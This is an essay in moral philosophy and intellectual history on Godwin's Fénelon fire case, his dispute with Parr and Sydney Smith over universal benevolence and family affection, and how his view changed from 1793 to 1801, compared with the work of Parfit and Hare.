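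These examples are not quite the same as the fire case. The tyrant and the conspirators had done something to bring on their deaths, but the servant in the palace has done nothing. Brutus was also a magistrate enforcing the law against his own sons. Many people could admire him and still think it monstrous to leave an innocent father in a fire. The examples do show that people sometimes face a real choice between a close relative and the public, and that posterity has not always blamed those who chose the public.

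Godwin also complained that Parr treated it as a crime even to call attention to so extreme a case. He replied that a case so rare can do no harm to family affection in ordinary life, whichever way we decide it. He also thought it contradictory to have a standard for judging actions and never consult it. In his view, we get better at applying a standard by trying it on cases "of a certain niceness and delicacy", meaning difficult ones.

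These two replies are in slight tension. If practising on the fire case makes people better at applying the standard, it will affect how they behave in ordinary situations, which is what worried Parr. Godwin can still hold that the effect will be good, but he can't use the rarity of the case to prove that there will be no effect.

Parr also cared about the size of the audience. In his letter of April 1800, he objects that Godwin used "every kind of vehicle" to carry his principles to every class of reader, when they might have done less harm in a metaphysical treatise. Pitt had reasoned similarly about the price of *Political Justice*. A philosopher could presumably think about the servant and the archbishop without ceasing to love his mother, but Parr was less confident that novel readers could do the same.

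Mackintosh had given his audience at Lincoln's Inn a more frightening account of where philanthropic projects lead. As Godwin reports it, he said that if the new philosophers ever came to power, they would prove as ferocious as the worst men of the French Revolution. Godwin heard this from a friend who came to him straight from the lecture, but he then lost his note of it and vouches only for the sense of what he quotes. Behind the abuse there may be an argument that anyone who learns to set aside his feelings for individuals will eventually disregard the individuals too. Godwin could reply that he had always declared himself an enemy of revolutions, but that would not settle how his readers would act if they had an army.

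He gave even less attention to the Cambridge preacher Robert Hall's sermon *Modern Infidelity Considered*, collected in *The Miscellaneous Works and Remains of the Rev. Robert Hall*. He said that it treated toleration and decorum with "infuriated contempt", but he did not answer its arguments.

### Benevolence as a disposition

Parr accepted universal benevolence in one sense. In a passage quoted in the Edinburgh Review, he approves of it as "an emotion of which general happiness is the cause", but not as a passion of which general happiness could often be the object. For example, someone who is glad to hear that a famine has ended in a distant country feels an emotion caused by the happiness of strangers, but that emotion needn't lead to any action. A passion makes us pursue something, and Parr thought that people can seldom pursue the happiness of the whole species. He wanted people to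 be disposed to wish others well and, "as opportunity may occur", to do good to those with whom they have no connection.

This last phrase echoes the text of his sermon, Galatians 6:10, in which Paul tells Christians to do good to all men as they have opportunity, "especially to those who are of the household of faith". The verse suited Parr because it includes everybody, and so covers the patients in the hospitals, but also allows a preference. However, "the household of faith" means fellow Christians, not relatives, so anyone who uses the verse to defend private affections has to argue that what Paul says about the church also applies to the family.

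Godwin could have accepted most of it. He too thought that benevolence should follow opportunity, and this was his main reason for saying that a father should usually attend to his own child. The father knows what the child needs and can do more than anyone else to shape its character. But Paul does not say what to do when we can either save a member of the household or do a much greater good to everyone else, but not both. "Especially" could mean that we should help our own people more often, or that we should help them first, however much others lose by it. A rescuer would have to save his mother only on the second reading.

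Godwin and Parr really did differ on passion. Godwin thought a person would be more perfect the more he tried "to elevate philanthropy into a passion". He wanted people to think about the general good as often as the pious say their prayers, and to spend part of every day preparing to be useful to strangers. The comparison with prayer is apt against a clergyman like Parr, who presumably believed that people can love a God they never see. Parr might have explained why they cannot also love humanity, some of whose members they meet every day.

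Parr's claim still has some merit. Godwin conceded in 1801 that the benefits of a book are "too remote an idea" to fill the imagination, which comes close to saying that it is hard to feel passion for the future readers of *Telemachus*. In the fire, however, the rescuer can feel strongly about either of the two people in front of him without trying to love the whole species.

Parr also worried that universal benevolence might occasionally become a passion. Like every other passion, he said, it would then "justify itself", and it would demand a hearing all the more loudly because its cause was weak. This is consistent with his first point, since universal benevolence could be lukewarm in most people and fanatical in a few. Godwin answered that he saw little danger "on that side". Yet he had just said that love of family, friendship and patriotism are all liable to excess, and that each needs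 strict limits. If philanthropy is to be a passion like these, he needs to explain why it alone can be left without a limit, and the history of France since 1792 made this hard to believe.

### The Samaritan

Early in the sermon Parr mentioned the parable of the good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a man whom robbers have left half dead, after a priest and a Levite have passed him by. The Samaritan comes from a people whom the Jews despised, and he looks after the man at his own expense. Parr said that "the blessed Author of Christianity has justified the deed". The story fits Parr's account of benevolence to strangers, since the Samaritan helped one man he came across and was not looking to benefit mankind.

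Godwin objected to the word "justified". He asked to speak as a divine, saying he had some training for it, and answered that Christ had instead *applauded* the deed and told all his followers to imitate it. Godwin added that Christ made the love of God and of our neighbour the sum of morality, and took "neighbour" to mean any fellow human being. He also said that Christ had repeatedly spoken slightingly of the private affections and had meant to give them "a very subordinate situation". Godwin cited no passage, but he could have used Luke 14:26, where Jesus says that a disciple must hate his own father and mother.

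Godwin's claim that Christ was one of the most conspicuous advocates of universal philanthropy must have especially annoyed Parr. In the letter that ended their friendship, the first reason Parr gave was that Godwin had misstated Christ's meaning in *The Enquirer*, his 1797 book of essays, and cast doubt on Christ's benevolence. Godwin remarked in his notes on the letter that Parr had been most cordial when he believed Godwin to be an atheist.

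Godwin's answer is fair as a point about one word, since Parr had chosen a strangely cool way to describe a famous act of kindness. But the parable doesn't settle much between them. The Samaritan helps a wounded man to whom he owes nothing by blood, nation or religion, which supports Godwin, but he does so from pity for the person in front of him and without calculating, which supports Parr. He also doesn't face the choice posed by the fire case. We do not know what Jesus would have said if the Samaritan's own father had been lying on the other side of the road, with time to save only one of them.

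### Utility and the attack Parr did not make

Parr's objections so far concern what people feel and what they do as a result. He says much less about whether it would be right to save Fénelon. He does call other virtues "equally obligatory" with benevolence. If he meant that a son has a duty to his father whatever the consequences for everyone else, he was contradicting Godwin directly. But in the same sentence he complains that when one virtue swells out of proportion, "the public good is impaired, rather than increased". Godwin could have made this objection himself, because it appeals to the general good.

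Godwin had often heard Parr praise utility, and he accused him of leaving it out of the sermon. One of Parr's hearers had told Godwin that Parr spoke against the principle from the pulpit, but Godwin found no mention of it in the published text. He then distinguished the motive for an act from the criterion by which we judge it, and classed nearly all of Parr's objections as concerning motive.

This limits what the objections could show, even if they were all true. If the right act is the one that does the most good, facts about human psychology can change our view of which act that is, and certainly of what to teach, but they can't show that a different standard is correct.

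Thomas Green had attacked the standard itself in the first pamphlet against Godwin. He identified Godwin's leading principle as the opinion that only the usefulness of an action makes it virtuous, and he denied that anyone could derive moral distinctions from utility. He granted, however, that if a reader accepted the principle, the rest of *Political Justice* followed irresistibly. Godwin declined the compliment, and recalls thinking that he could leave Green to be answered by Dr Parr.

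Godwin was astonished that Parr's notes praised Green for his "penetration, taste, and large views in philosophy". According to Godwin, Parr made Green's view look compatible with his own by quoting one of Green's sentences, leaving out the next, and stressing the words "altogether" and "alone", so that Green seems to say only that virtue is not *entirely* a matter of utility. Godwin thought no impartial reader would accept this reading, since Green had named the writers he was opposing, and they included Hume and the theologian William Paley, who both defended utility. Godwin's argument concerns Parr's consistency and does not show that Green was wrong. Green's objection is the only one in this part of the controversy that would refute Godwin outright if it were true, and Godwin barely answers it.

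Parr came a little nearer to defending a separate duty when he discussed gratitude. Godwin had cited the American theologian Jonathan Edwards in the margin, and Parr protested that Edwards had denied only that gratitude was *true* virtue, while allowing that it was virtue of a kind. Godwin replied that he had cited Edwards out of honesty, because an essay by Edwards had first led him to his opinion. He dismissed the distinction by saying that he was too humane to disturb the enjoyment of anyone who found it instructive. A serious reply would have been more useful, because if a benefactor or a parent has even a weak claim on us that does not come from the general good, the word "my" has some force after all.

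Parr also passed on a remark from people he described as skilled in controversy, who said that Godwin had surrendered so many outworks by admitting the private affections that he could scarcely hold the citadel. Godwin answered that the citadel was the progress of the human race in knowledge, virtue and institutions. He argued that loving one's children does not stop people from learning, and that a father who educates a child well also gives society a useful member. This is a reasonable defence of the book's hopes for the future. The fire case, though, rests on the standard of the general good, and Godwin's real defence of that standard was that his concession concerned only the motives from which people should usually act.

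### Sydney Smith's verdict

Smith, a clergyman himself, only partly took Parr's side. He thought the attack on Godwin was much the best part of the sermon, and that Parr had exposed the folly of making universal benevolence our immediate motive, though he added that this was not very difficult. But in the Edinburgh Review he also called Godwin "unquestionably right" about the principle on which all morals rest.

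Smith starts from a weakness in Parr's appeal to nature. Rapine and revenge are as natural as the love between parents and children, and that love can itself lead to crimes when it overpowers a person's sense of justice. We therefore need a principle outside nature for deciding which natural impulses to obey. Smith finds it in general utility. He holds that a son's duty to his parent is not an ultimate moral principle and deserves praise only because it promotes the good of everybody.

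Smith then argues that we should usually follow our affections anyway, because each of us knows and can influence so little that we do better to trust feelings mankind has long approved than to work out how every trifling event affects the interests of the world. Godwin's mistake, he says, was to shut these feelings out, which deprived him of the most powerful means of reaching his own end. Smith compares him to someone who wants a ship's crew to care so much about the ship's general welfare that no sailor ever pulls a particular rope.

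Smith's comparison is not entirely fair, because Godwin had said in 1793 that people should ordinarily provide for their wives and children before strangers. In Smith's terms, Godwin wanted the sailors to pull the ropes, but for the sake of the ship. Smith can conclude that they would stop pulling only by borrowing Parr's claim that people who think hard about the whole lose interest in their own part of it.

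In Smith's review, Parr appears sensible but not very acute. Smith complains that he writes as if a desire for the universal good were "a pardonable weakness", and as if love of family could never go too far. Parr makes up for this a little later in the sermon, but he never says what gives the private affections their value or where they should stop. This gap is serious, because a reader who accepted the whole sermon would know that he ought to love his father more than a stranger, but not how much more, or whether he should lie, steal or let a thousand people die for him. Godwin had similarly set no limit on philanthropy.

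Smith reviewed Godwin's reply in the same issue and was surprised by how much good sense he found in it; Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical attributes that review to him as well. He agreed that Parr had neglected the criterion, and he reprinted Godwin's passage on why a father should attend to his own child, which he thought clearer than anything in the sermon. But the pages on population convinced him that Godwin was incurable. Godwin had mentioned the exposure of infants, in the ancient world and in China, as a check on population to set against the vice and misery in Malthus's theory, though he hoped that no country in Europe would ever need it. Smith described this as a plan for "abortion and child-murder" and advised Godwin to have his head shaved and blistered.

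Smith does not discuss Fénelon in either review. But his principle seems to require a son in the burning palace to leave his parent and save Fénelon for the general good, just as a captain who needs every hand at the pumps will order a sailor to leave his rope, however well he has looked after it. Smith could avoid this conclusion only by showing that the general good is better served when sons always save their parents.

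## How Godwin changed his view of family affection, 1793 to 1801

In 1793 Godwin already agreed with most people that a father should ordinarily provide for his wife and children before providing for strangers. He differed from them in wanting the father to do this because justice required it, and he gave little credit to the affection that would lead most fathers to do it anyway.

Godwin's low opinion of family love in 1793 fits what he then believed about the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in the first edition of *Political Justice* that people who clearly perceive a moral truth will act on it, without any help from feeling. If that is right, a father doesn't need love to make him feed his children. Love can only interfere, by making him favour them when justice favours someone else. Between 1793 and 1801 Godwin gave up this view of the mind, and with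 it his low opinion of family love. He had put most of the change in writing before Parr preached in April 1800.

### What he wrote before the sermon

Godwin gave feeling a much larger role in the second and third editions. In the "Summary of Principles" at the front of the third, he says that feelings direct our voluntary actions and that reason "has no tendency to excite us to action". We use reason to compare our feelings and judge which should prevail. But he also says there that justice requires me to judge as an impartial spectator would and to "divest myself of retrospect to my own predilections". In the chapter on justice, he still holds that "pure, unadulterated justice" favours saving Fénelon over the rescuer's father.

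Weston (2014), in *William Godwin and Political Justice*, calls the third edition a bewildering and occasionally contradictory amalgam, and cites another scholar who finds that the summary flatly contradicts the text that follows it. On family affection, the edition is more incomplete than contradictory. Someone can consistently hold that only feelings move us and that we should judge as if we had no favourites. But Godwin then needs to explain which feelings will lead people to act on their impartial judgment, and in 1797 he had not yet worked this out.

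Godwin came closer to an answer in *The Enquirer*, his book of essays from the same year. Pamela Clemit, in Enlightenment and Dissent (1993), highlights his remark that man has "not only an understanding to reason, but a heart to feel". She also points to a distinction between the "greater morality" of exceptional people's public actions and the "lesser moralities", such as politeness, which everyone can practise daily. When he wrote the fire case, Godwin had been interested mainly in the greater kind.

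Godwin stated his new view most fully in a private list of books he wanted to write, which he drew up in 1798, soon after the third edition came out, and which Kegan Paul prints in his biography. The first book listed is "First Principles of Morals", meant mainly to correct errors in the early part of *Political Justice*, which Godwin now thought neglected "the empire of feeling". Reason, he wrote, cannot move a single limb of our bodies. Everyone knows more about family and close friends than about strangers, and so inevitably thinks and worries more about them. Godwin saw scarcely anything to censure in this, within due bounds. A virtuous man's kindnesses would come from a naturally kind disposition and certainly not from "a sentiment of general utility". But utility, "though not the source, will be the regulator" of what he does, and from time to time he will check whether his efforts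 for family and friends are producing as much happiness as he can produce.

Godwin never wrote the new treatise of morals he had in mind. Weston quotes an undated note in which he longs to start afresh on it and complains that a poor man can write only what will sell at once. This may be why he first published his revised views in a biography and a novel. In the second edition (1798) of the biography, his memoir of Wollstonecraft, he says that "true wisdom" recommends individual attachments because they keep the mind active, and it is better to be "a living being, than a stock or a stone". He adds that a man who lives among his family has many chances to give pleasure, "minute in the detail, yet not trivial in the amount".

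The novel was *St. Leon* (December 1799), whose hero possesses the philosopher's stone and the elixir of life. Kegan Paul thought Godwin meant to show that such gifts are worth nothing compared with domestic affection. Godwin expected readers of *Political Justice* to accuse him of inconsistency, so he reprinted the passage from the memoir in his preface. He wrote that private affections are inseparable from human nature and compatible with "a profound and active sense of justice". He saw no reason to change the principle of justice itself.

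In the same preface, from December 1799, he says that he had wanted to modify the early chapters of *Political Justice* "for more than four years". His dissatisfaction therefore began no later than the end of 1795, around the time the second edition appeared. The claim is slightly awkward because he had since revised the whole book for the third edition and could have made the change then. Either he was too busy in 1797, which is possible in a year when he married and lost his wife, or he knew that something was wrong but not yet how to fix it.

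In 1800 he wrote a private note, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that lists three errors in *Political Justice*:

1. "Stoicism", by which he meant forgetting that morality rests only on pleasure and pain.
2. "Sandemanianism", or forgetting that people act from what they feel and not from what they judge to be true.
3. His "unqualified condemnation" of love for family and friends.

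The second name comes from Robert Sandeman, the leader of a strict Calvinist sect. At eleven, Godwin became the pupil of a Norwich minister who admired Sandeman. Sandeman taught that God saves or damns people solely according to whether their understanding judges rightly. Godwin lost the religion, but he came to think that he had gone on treating correct judgment as the one thing that matters.

The second error helps to explain the third. Anyone who believes that judgment alone moves people to act will see family love as competing with judgment. Once Godwin decided that people act only from feeling, he could no longer dismiss family affections, which are the strongest benevolent feelings most people have. He described the third error too harshly, since even in 1793 he had allowed that people should ordinarily provide for their families first. He had condemned the affections as reasons for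 acting but approved of most of what they lead people to do.

### Motive and criterion

In his 1801 reply to Parr, Godwin explained the change by distinguishing an action's motive from its criterion. The motive is the feeling, passion or habit that makes someone act. The criterion is the standard we use to judge, from the action's effects, whether it was virtuous.

Suppose a father gets out of bed at three in the morning because his daughter has a fever and he is afraid for her. On Godwin's view, whatever his motive, he acts rightly if getting up does more good than anything else he could do. It almost certainly does, even though he isn't thinking about the human race, because he can't do much for anyone else at that hour.

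Now suppose that he is the only doctor in the village. His daughter has a cold, and a neighbour's child has stopped breathing properly. He loves his daughter as much as before and may still want to be at her bedside, but under the criterion he should go to the neighbour's child.

Godwin said that "all the error of which I am conscious" concerned the motive. He had once thought that his principles and the common ones would usually lead to the same external action, but from entirely different motives. He now thought that in most cases both the action and the motive should be nearly the same.

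| | Godwin in 1793 | Godwin in 1801 |
|---|---|---|
| What a parent should usually do | Provide for the family first | Provide for the family first |
| What should usually move the parent | Concern for the general good | Love of the family |
| What makes the action right | The general good | The general good |

He explained that he had been so intent on the criterion when he wrote the book that he threw "an undue degree of slight and discredit" on the ordinary motives of virtue, which he now considered the most practicable ones. He expressed only mild regret. He had never meant to be a dictator whose sayings people must accept, and he thought that finding errors in a book teaches readers to use their own understanding. He had expressed stronger regret privately in the plan of 1798, where he called some of his past judgments "absurd and precipitate" and said that they had made him profoundly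 ashamed.

Godwin also changed his account of virtuous action without saying so. Lamb points out that in *Political Justice* he had defined a virtuous action as one that both proceeds from a benevolent intention and tends to increase general happiness. In the reply he says that we can find out whether an action is virtuous *only* by examining its effects. A man who founds a hospital out of vanity would fail the earlier test but pass the later one. Godwin may not have noticed the difference, because he was thinking about loving parents, who pass both. But the change made his new position much easier to state, because if benevolence towards everyone had to be part of the motive, a father who thinks only of his daughter would not quite count as virtuous, however much good he did.

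### Why the general good favours families

Godwin defended family affection by arguing that anyone who wanted the greatest total happiness, and cared equally about everybody, would want parents to look after their own children. He did not base this defence on a special right of parents to favour their children.

Godwin argues partly that a person's day divides into many small portions, and that in most of them he can do nothing useful for distant strangers but can often do something for the people in his house. Whoever wants to be "the best moral economist of his time" will therefore spend much of it on them. A father has further reason to attend to his child because he knows the child and can influence its future. In the plan of 1798, Godwin had also argued that we can do few things to benefit the world at large, and that these tend to be either petty or uncertain in their results, while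 what we do for those close to us is either important or constant.

These considerations explain why parents should spend their efforts on their own children, but not why they should do it *from love*. A conscientious guardian who felt nothing could have the same knowledge, opportunities and influence. Godwin could have said all this in 1793, and did say some of it. To justify his change of view, he needed reasons for wanting people to feel that love as well.

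Godwin had three reasons for valuing family affection. The first is that feeling moves people to act. In 1798 he thought it impossible for us to smile only when an abstract principle of philanthropy prompted it. The second, from the memoir, is that attachments keep the mind alive and so benefit the person who feels them. The third and most ambitious, also from the memoir, is that domestic affection trains people for wider sympathies. It kindles a man's sensibility and can be expected to make him "more prompt in the service of strangers and the public".

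This brought Godwin surprisingly close to Burke, who had also thought that affection for those nearby leads to love of mankind. But Godwin added the condition that the man must have "a liberal and manly spirit", and in the reply he gives plenty of examples of parents and patriots in whom this training failed completely. He offers no evidence about how often love of one's family widens into concern for strangers. Without such evidence, the claim that the general good favours strong family feeling rests mostly on the other two reasons, which are probably enough for ordinary life.

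The defence also does not depend on blood. Fanny, Wollstonecraft's elder daughter, was not Godwin's child, but she lived in his house, used his name and depended on him. Every reason he gives for looking after his own daughter applies to her too. The reasons are weak, though, for a grown son who lives a hundred miles from his father and sees him once a year. Many people would say the son still owes his father special consideration, but Godwin could agree only if he found that it would do some good.

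### The limits he kept

Godwin still thought that family love needed limits. He said he must take care not to love a parent or child so much as to "intrench upon an important and paramount public good". The words "important and paramount" seem to mean that only a large gain to strangers could outweigh a family tie, whereas in 1793 any gain, however slight, could in principle do so. But he had not changed his criterion, since he also says that what a man does for his child is virtuous only in proportion as it squares with the general good. He was probably describing when a loving parent ought to stop and think, since no parent could do so for every slight gain to a stranger.

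Godwin gave different answers about how often a good person should check his affections against the criterion of the general good. In his private plan of 1798, the answer was "from time to time". In his public reply to Parr in 1801, he did not require a man to keep the abstract principle in mind while he was busy helping his child. But he also said that a virtuous character needs a "very frequent and a very energetic" recollection of the criterion, and that the well-instructed person "continually" keeps in mind the principles that limit each affection. He could reconcile these statements by saying that a father should think about the general good often, but not while helping his child. Still, he asked for much more checking in 1801 than in 1798, perhaps because he was answering a sermon in which, as he complained, Parr never mentioned the criterion.

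More checking can weaken the family affection that Godwin had come to value. If a father regularly asks himself whether spending the evening with his daughter is the best use of his time, his affection may come to feel conditional to her, and perhaps to him. Godwin trusted that the feelings would survive this, for the same reason that he thought Parr's fears exaggerated.

### Why he changed his mind

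In the note of 1800, Godwin gave most of the credit to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, saying that the second and third errors "owe their destruction" to his reading of it. His writings support this account. Hume had argued that reason alone can never produce an action, and Godwin's remarks about reason in the third edition and the plan of 1798 are close to paraphrases of that argument. He did not fully agree with Hume, who denied that there is any such passion as the love of mankind, because he still hoped to encourage one.

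Mark Philp gives a broader explanation, as Weston reports it. Godwin wrote the first edition among Rational Dissenters, a close-knit group who shared many of its assumptions. The book's success brought him into a larger and more mainstream society, where people took moral feeling seriously and read the literature of sensibility. If so, Hume was one influence among several, and the one a philosopher would be most likely to remember as decisive.

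Wollstonecraft may have been responsible for the change. Godwin had no wife or children when he wrote the fire case, and by the end of 1797 he was a widower with two small girls to bring up. His contemporaries noticed the connection. In her published correspondence with the American minister William Ellery Channing, the English writer Lucy Aikin recalls that Godwin first built his system "with a total disregard of the passions", and says she found it beautiful to observe him in "his own experience of the tenderest ties".

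The dates do not perfectly fit the idea that Wollstonecraft changed Godwin's view. They had met once in 1791 without much liking each other, met again in January 1796, and became lovers that August. If he had been dissatisfied with his early chapters since 1795, she cannot have started that dissatisfaction. He may have misdated it by a year, in which case she could have. But the second edition, which already gave more weight to feeling, was certainly in print before they met again. It is easier to believe that she influenced what he said later. The claim that someone without attachments is a stock or a stone doesn't follow from anything in Hume about reason and motives, and it appears in a book about her.

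Hostile criticism is the weakest explanation of how the change began. By Godwin's own account, nobody attacked *Political Justice* until the middle of 1797. His account calls for some caution, because an author under attack has reason to say that he spotted the mistake first. But the plan of 1798 was private, and he wrote it before Mackintosh lectured and two years before Parr preached. The critics more plausibly affected what he did with his new opinion. By December 1799 he had good reason to tell the public that he was not an enemy of the family, and the preface to a novel would reach many people who would never read the book itself.

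### Whether he recanted

Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical summarises Sydney Smith's review of the reply as approving Godwin's "recantation" (the indexer's word) of the principle that general utility should be "the immediate motive to our actions". The summary describes Godwin's change accurately, since by 1801 he wanted people to provide for their families out of love rather than, as in 1793, out of concern for the general good.

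Godwin thought he was repairing one part of his system so that readers would stop rejecting the rest. When Smith joked that Godwin was incurable after all, he assumed that Godwin had begun to move away from the system and then relapsed.

Lamb complains that writers on Godwin, including his biographer Don Locke, often imply that he gave up impartiality and rejected the argument of the fire case after Wollstonecraft's death and the attacks on him. Lamb cites the reply itself as evidence against this, since Godwin there praises the domestic affections largely because they serve utility and insists that they must give way to a paramount public good. Lamb also disagrees with Singer, Cannold and Kuhse's *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics* (1995), which describes what was left after the revisions as a "muted impartialism".

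"Muted" seems a fair description of how Godwin now expected people to think and feel on an ordinary day, but it does not fit his standard of right action, which gave a parent's happiness no more weight in 1801 than in 1793. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is therefore right that he never abandoned the case or the duty to bring about the greatest good, and the broader claim that he recanted is mistaken. He reprinted the story of Fénelon and the valet in the reply and defended it, though he allowed that the value of filial habits might affect the calculation.

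Godwin was still thinking about revising *Political Justice* in his seventies. Weston quotes a fragment from about 1831 in which Godwin wonders whether he could "take away all paradox" from the book and leave only "deep & sublime truth", though it is hard to say whether he thought the fire case was paradox or truth. Weston also mentions a prospectus for a new edition, which Godwin drafted in 1832.

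## Godwin's second verdict: one rescue weighed against a lifelong habit

After reprinting the story of Fénelon and the valet in his reply to Parr, Godwin asked how far his new respect for family affection changed the answer. In 1793 he had been certain that a son ought to leave his father in the fire. He now made three observations:

- Few people would severely blame a son who saved his father, even if he did wrong.
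- Saving the father might not be wrong after all, because leaving him would violate a valuable habit.
- A son who saved Fénelon would have to do it from passion, not from cold calculation.

Godwin argues in the alternative. When he discusses blame, he assumes that saving the father does less good than saving Fénelon, but he questions that assumption when he turns to habit.

### Wrong, but hardly to blame

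If the son saves his father when Fénelon's survival would have done more good, he has acted wrongly by Godwin's criterion. But Godwin says that we are "rightly accustomed" to consider a man "in the aggregate", as a machine that produces many benefits or many evils, and not to take his actions one at a time. A son who runs to his father "without pause or hesitation" has his heart in the right place, because he shows a feeling that will lead him to a thousand good actions.

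This relies on the difference between motive and criterion, which Singer and colleagues find already in Joseph Butler's sermons of 1726. Godwin adds that we should judge a motive by its effects over a whole life, so a good motive may sometimes have bad results.

In the 1980s the philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of case "blameless wrongdoing". In his example, a mother named Clare can save either her own child or several strangers. She saves her child because she loves him, and the strangers die. Clare believes that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, so she believes she acted wrongly. But she also believes it would have been wrong to rid herself of her love for her child, because people who love their children generally make the world better. Since she acted on a motive she ought to keep, she thinks she has no need to feel remorse or to resolve to act differently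 next time.

The son in Godwin's example is in nearly the same position as Parfit's Clare. The main difference is that Parfit discusses what Clare should think of herself, while Godwin discusses what onlookers would think of the son. Godwin also says only that few people would blame the son "severely", which leaves room for some mild blame.

Calling the son's choice wrong rather than right still matters to other people, even if nobody should blame him much and he shouldn't try to become a man who would act differently. A passer-by with no relative in the palace doesn't have the son's excuse, and on Godwin's view he should go straight to Fénelon. Anyone choosing a bodyguard for the archbishop would also have a reason not to choose the valet's son.

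A good disposition also does not make every act that comes from it right. Parfit imagines a criminal who will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The man agrees, knowing that the criminal will later use the film to threaten his career and that he himself will then help with minor crimes to protect it. He was right to agree, since this saved his children, but helping with the crimes is still wrong. So Godwin can consistently admire the son's disposition and condemn his choice.

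The excuse has a limit that Godwin doesn't mention. Judging a man in the aggregate means adding up the results of what he does. Suppose that a son's love for his family does 5,000 units of good over his life, and that saving his father instead of Fénelon does 1,000 units of harm. The son has still done 4,000 units of good on balance. But if the loss of Fénelon does 10,000 units of harm, the son has done more harm than good, and judging him in the aggregate counts against him. Parfit saw that the same might be true of Clare, since the deaths of several strangers could outweigh all the good her love had ever done. He replied on her behalf that she had no reason to expect this when she let herself love her child, and that she could not have stopped loving him in the time available. Godwin could say the same of the son, but the excuse would then rest on what the son could foresee and not on the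 sum of his results.

### The action against the habit

Godwin's point about habit is the most original part of his answer. He says that the saving of Fénelon "is to be set against the habit". The son must consider whether he will add more to human happiness by acting on "the utility of the case separately taken" or by refusing to violate a habit that produces "a series of successive utilities".

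This too can be put into symbols, though Godwin uses none. Let *G* be the gain from saving Fénelon instead of the father, leaving the habit out of account. Let *A* be the value of everything that the son's habit of family affection would go on to do, and let *s* be the share of that value which one breach would destroy. Then the son should save Fénelon only if

*G* > *s* × *A*

Suppose that the gain is 1,000 units and the habit is worth 5,000.

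| Share of the habit lost | Cost of the breach | Gain from saving Fénelon | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 500 | 1,000 | Fénelon |
| 20 per cent | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |
| 30 per cent | 1,500 | 1,000 | The father |

These numbers are invented, and Godwin supplies none of his own. He says that the answer depends on "the inequality of the alternative", which is *G*, but he doesn't say how large *G* is, how much the habit is worth or how much of it one breach would destroy. He also writes of the "infinite importance" of the domestic affections to the culture of the heart, though he is probably exaggerating. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that the son should save his father however many readers *Telemachus* might have, and that no public good could ever be "paramount", though Godwin had just said that some are. His 1801 verdict is therefore that the son should save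 Fénelon if the gain is large enough and the habit would survive well enough, whereas his 1793 verdict was unconditional.

Doubts about the unwritten book also matter much more once the habit is counted. With the earlier figures for the two lives, an impartial rescuer who ignored habits could justify saving Fénelon if he thought *Telemachus* had just a 1 in 30 chance of success. If breaking the habit counts as a loss of 500 units, the chance must be at least 45 per cent. A son who thinks success as likely as not should still save Fénelon, but the margin is small.

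Singer and colleagues connect this passage to the modern debate between act-utilitarianism and rule-utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule or habit that does good in general. They note that David Hume and Richard Price had drawn a similar distinction before Godwin. Godwin seems to remain an act-utilitarian here. A rule-utilitarian would follow whichever habit is best, regardless of the gain in this particular fire, but Godwin makes the answer depend on that gain. He still judges the rescue by its total effects, and now includes one that he had overlooked.

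Deciding what belongs in *A* is harder than it looks. The father's enjoyment of his son's love is already part of the value of saving him, so it can't count again. And if the father dies, he is no longer there to receive the son's affection. *A* must therefore consist of what the son will do for his mother, his children, his friends and anyone else who benefits from his being an affectionate man. Oddly, this gives a man with a large family a strong reason to save his father, because he has a lot of future affection to protect. An only son with no wife or children has a much weaker reason, although most people would think he had at least as much reason to save the only relative he has.

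### Whether one breach does any damage

If the son reaches the palace alone at night, carries Fénelon out, and never tells anyone that he could have saved his father, the rescue does not weaken anyone else's affections. Preserving the habit of affection would then be a reason to save the father only if saving Fénelon would weaken the son's own affections, and Godwin gives strong reasons to think it would not.

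One is his claim that so rare a case cannot harm family affection in ordinary life. If that is also true of the son, *s* is zero and the son should always save Fénelon. Godwin could sensibly reply that he meant readers considering the question in the abstract, not a son who hears his father die, but he doesn't make that distinction.

The other is Godwin's confidence, against Parr, that the affections recover by themselves. The more easily they recover, the weaker the father's claim to rescue. Parr would have to set *s* much higher, so a follower of Godwin who accepted Parr's psychology would have a better reason to save his father than one who accepted Godwin's.

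Only the damage that the breach itself causes to the habit belongs in *s*, not what the breach reveals about how strong the habit already was. If a son can leave his father without a struggle, he probably didn't love him much before he reached the palace. Onlookers may reasonably think less of him, but carrying his father out would not have made his affection stronger.

Publicity could change the result. If a thousand people hear what the son did, each has family affections worth 5,000 units, and each loses a tenth of one per cent of them, the total loss is 5,000, which is five times the gain. But people may not react this way. Godwin felt "transports of admiration" for Decius and Regulus, Romans said to have died for their country, and he thought such stories had stirred thousands of others. A public sacrifice might leave its audience more generous and no less fond of their families. Either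 way, the right choice may depend on who is watching, so that a son ought to save his father in front of a crowd but Fénelon when nobody is there. Many people would take this as a sign that the calculation has missed what matters.

### Keeping a habit while making exceptions

Later philosophers added to the earlier debate about impartiality by asking whether a person can keep a habitual disposition and override it at will. This is an exception to the claim, in the abstract of Singer and colleagues' article, that the modern debate adds little to the earlier one.

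In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, such as keeping promises, and feel bad when they break these principles. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, and use this to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them. According to the Utilitarianism.net profile *Richard M Hare*, he first put forward the two levels in 1963 and developed them fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

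Hare describes two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" knows everything, has no human weaknesses and needs only critical thinking. The "prole", whose name comes from Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically and has to take his principles from others. Real people are a bit of both. In these terms, the son's habit of looking after his father is an intuitive principle, and Godwin's criterion is what the archangel would use.

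Hare thinks people can break such a principle in one case and still hold it. He cites the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which a warship's commander drops depth charges on an enemy submarine, knowing they will kill shipwrecked men in the water. If he lets the submarine go, it will sink more ships. He decides he ought to attack but is in anguish about it, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he were not. The anguish shows that he still holds his principle against killing the innocent. By the same reasoning, a son who saved Fénelon and was tormented by it might have lost very little of his habit, which suggests a low value for *s*.

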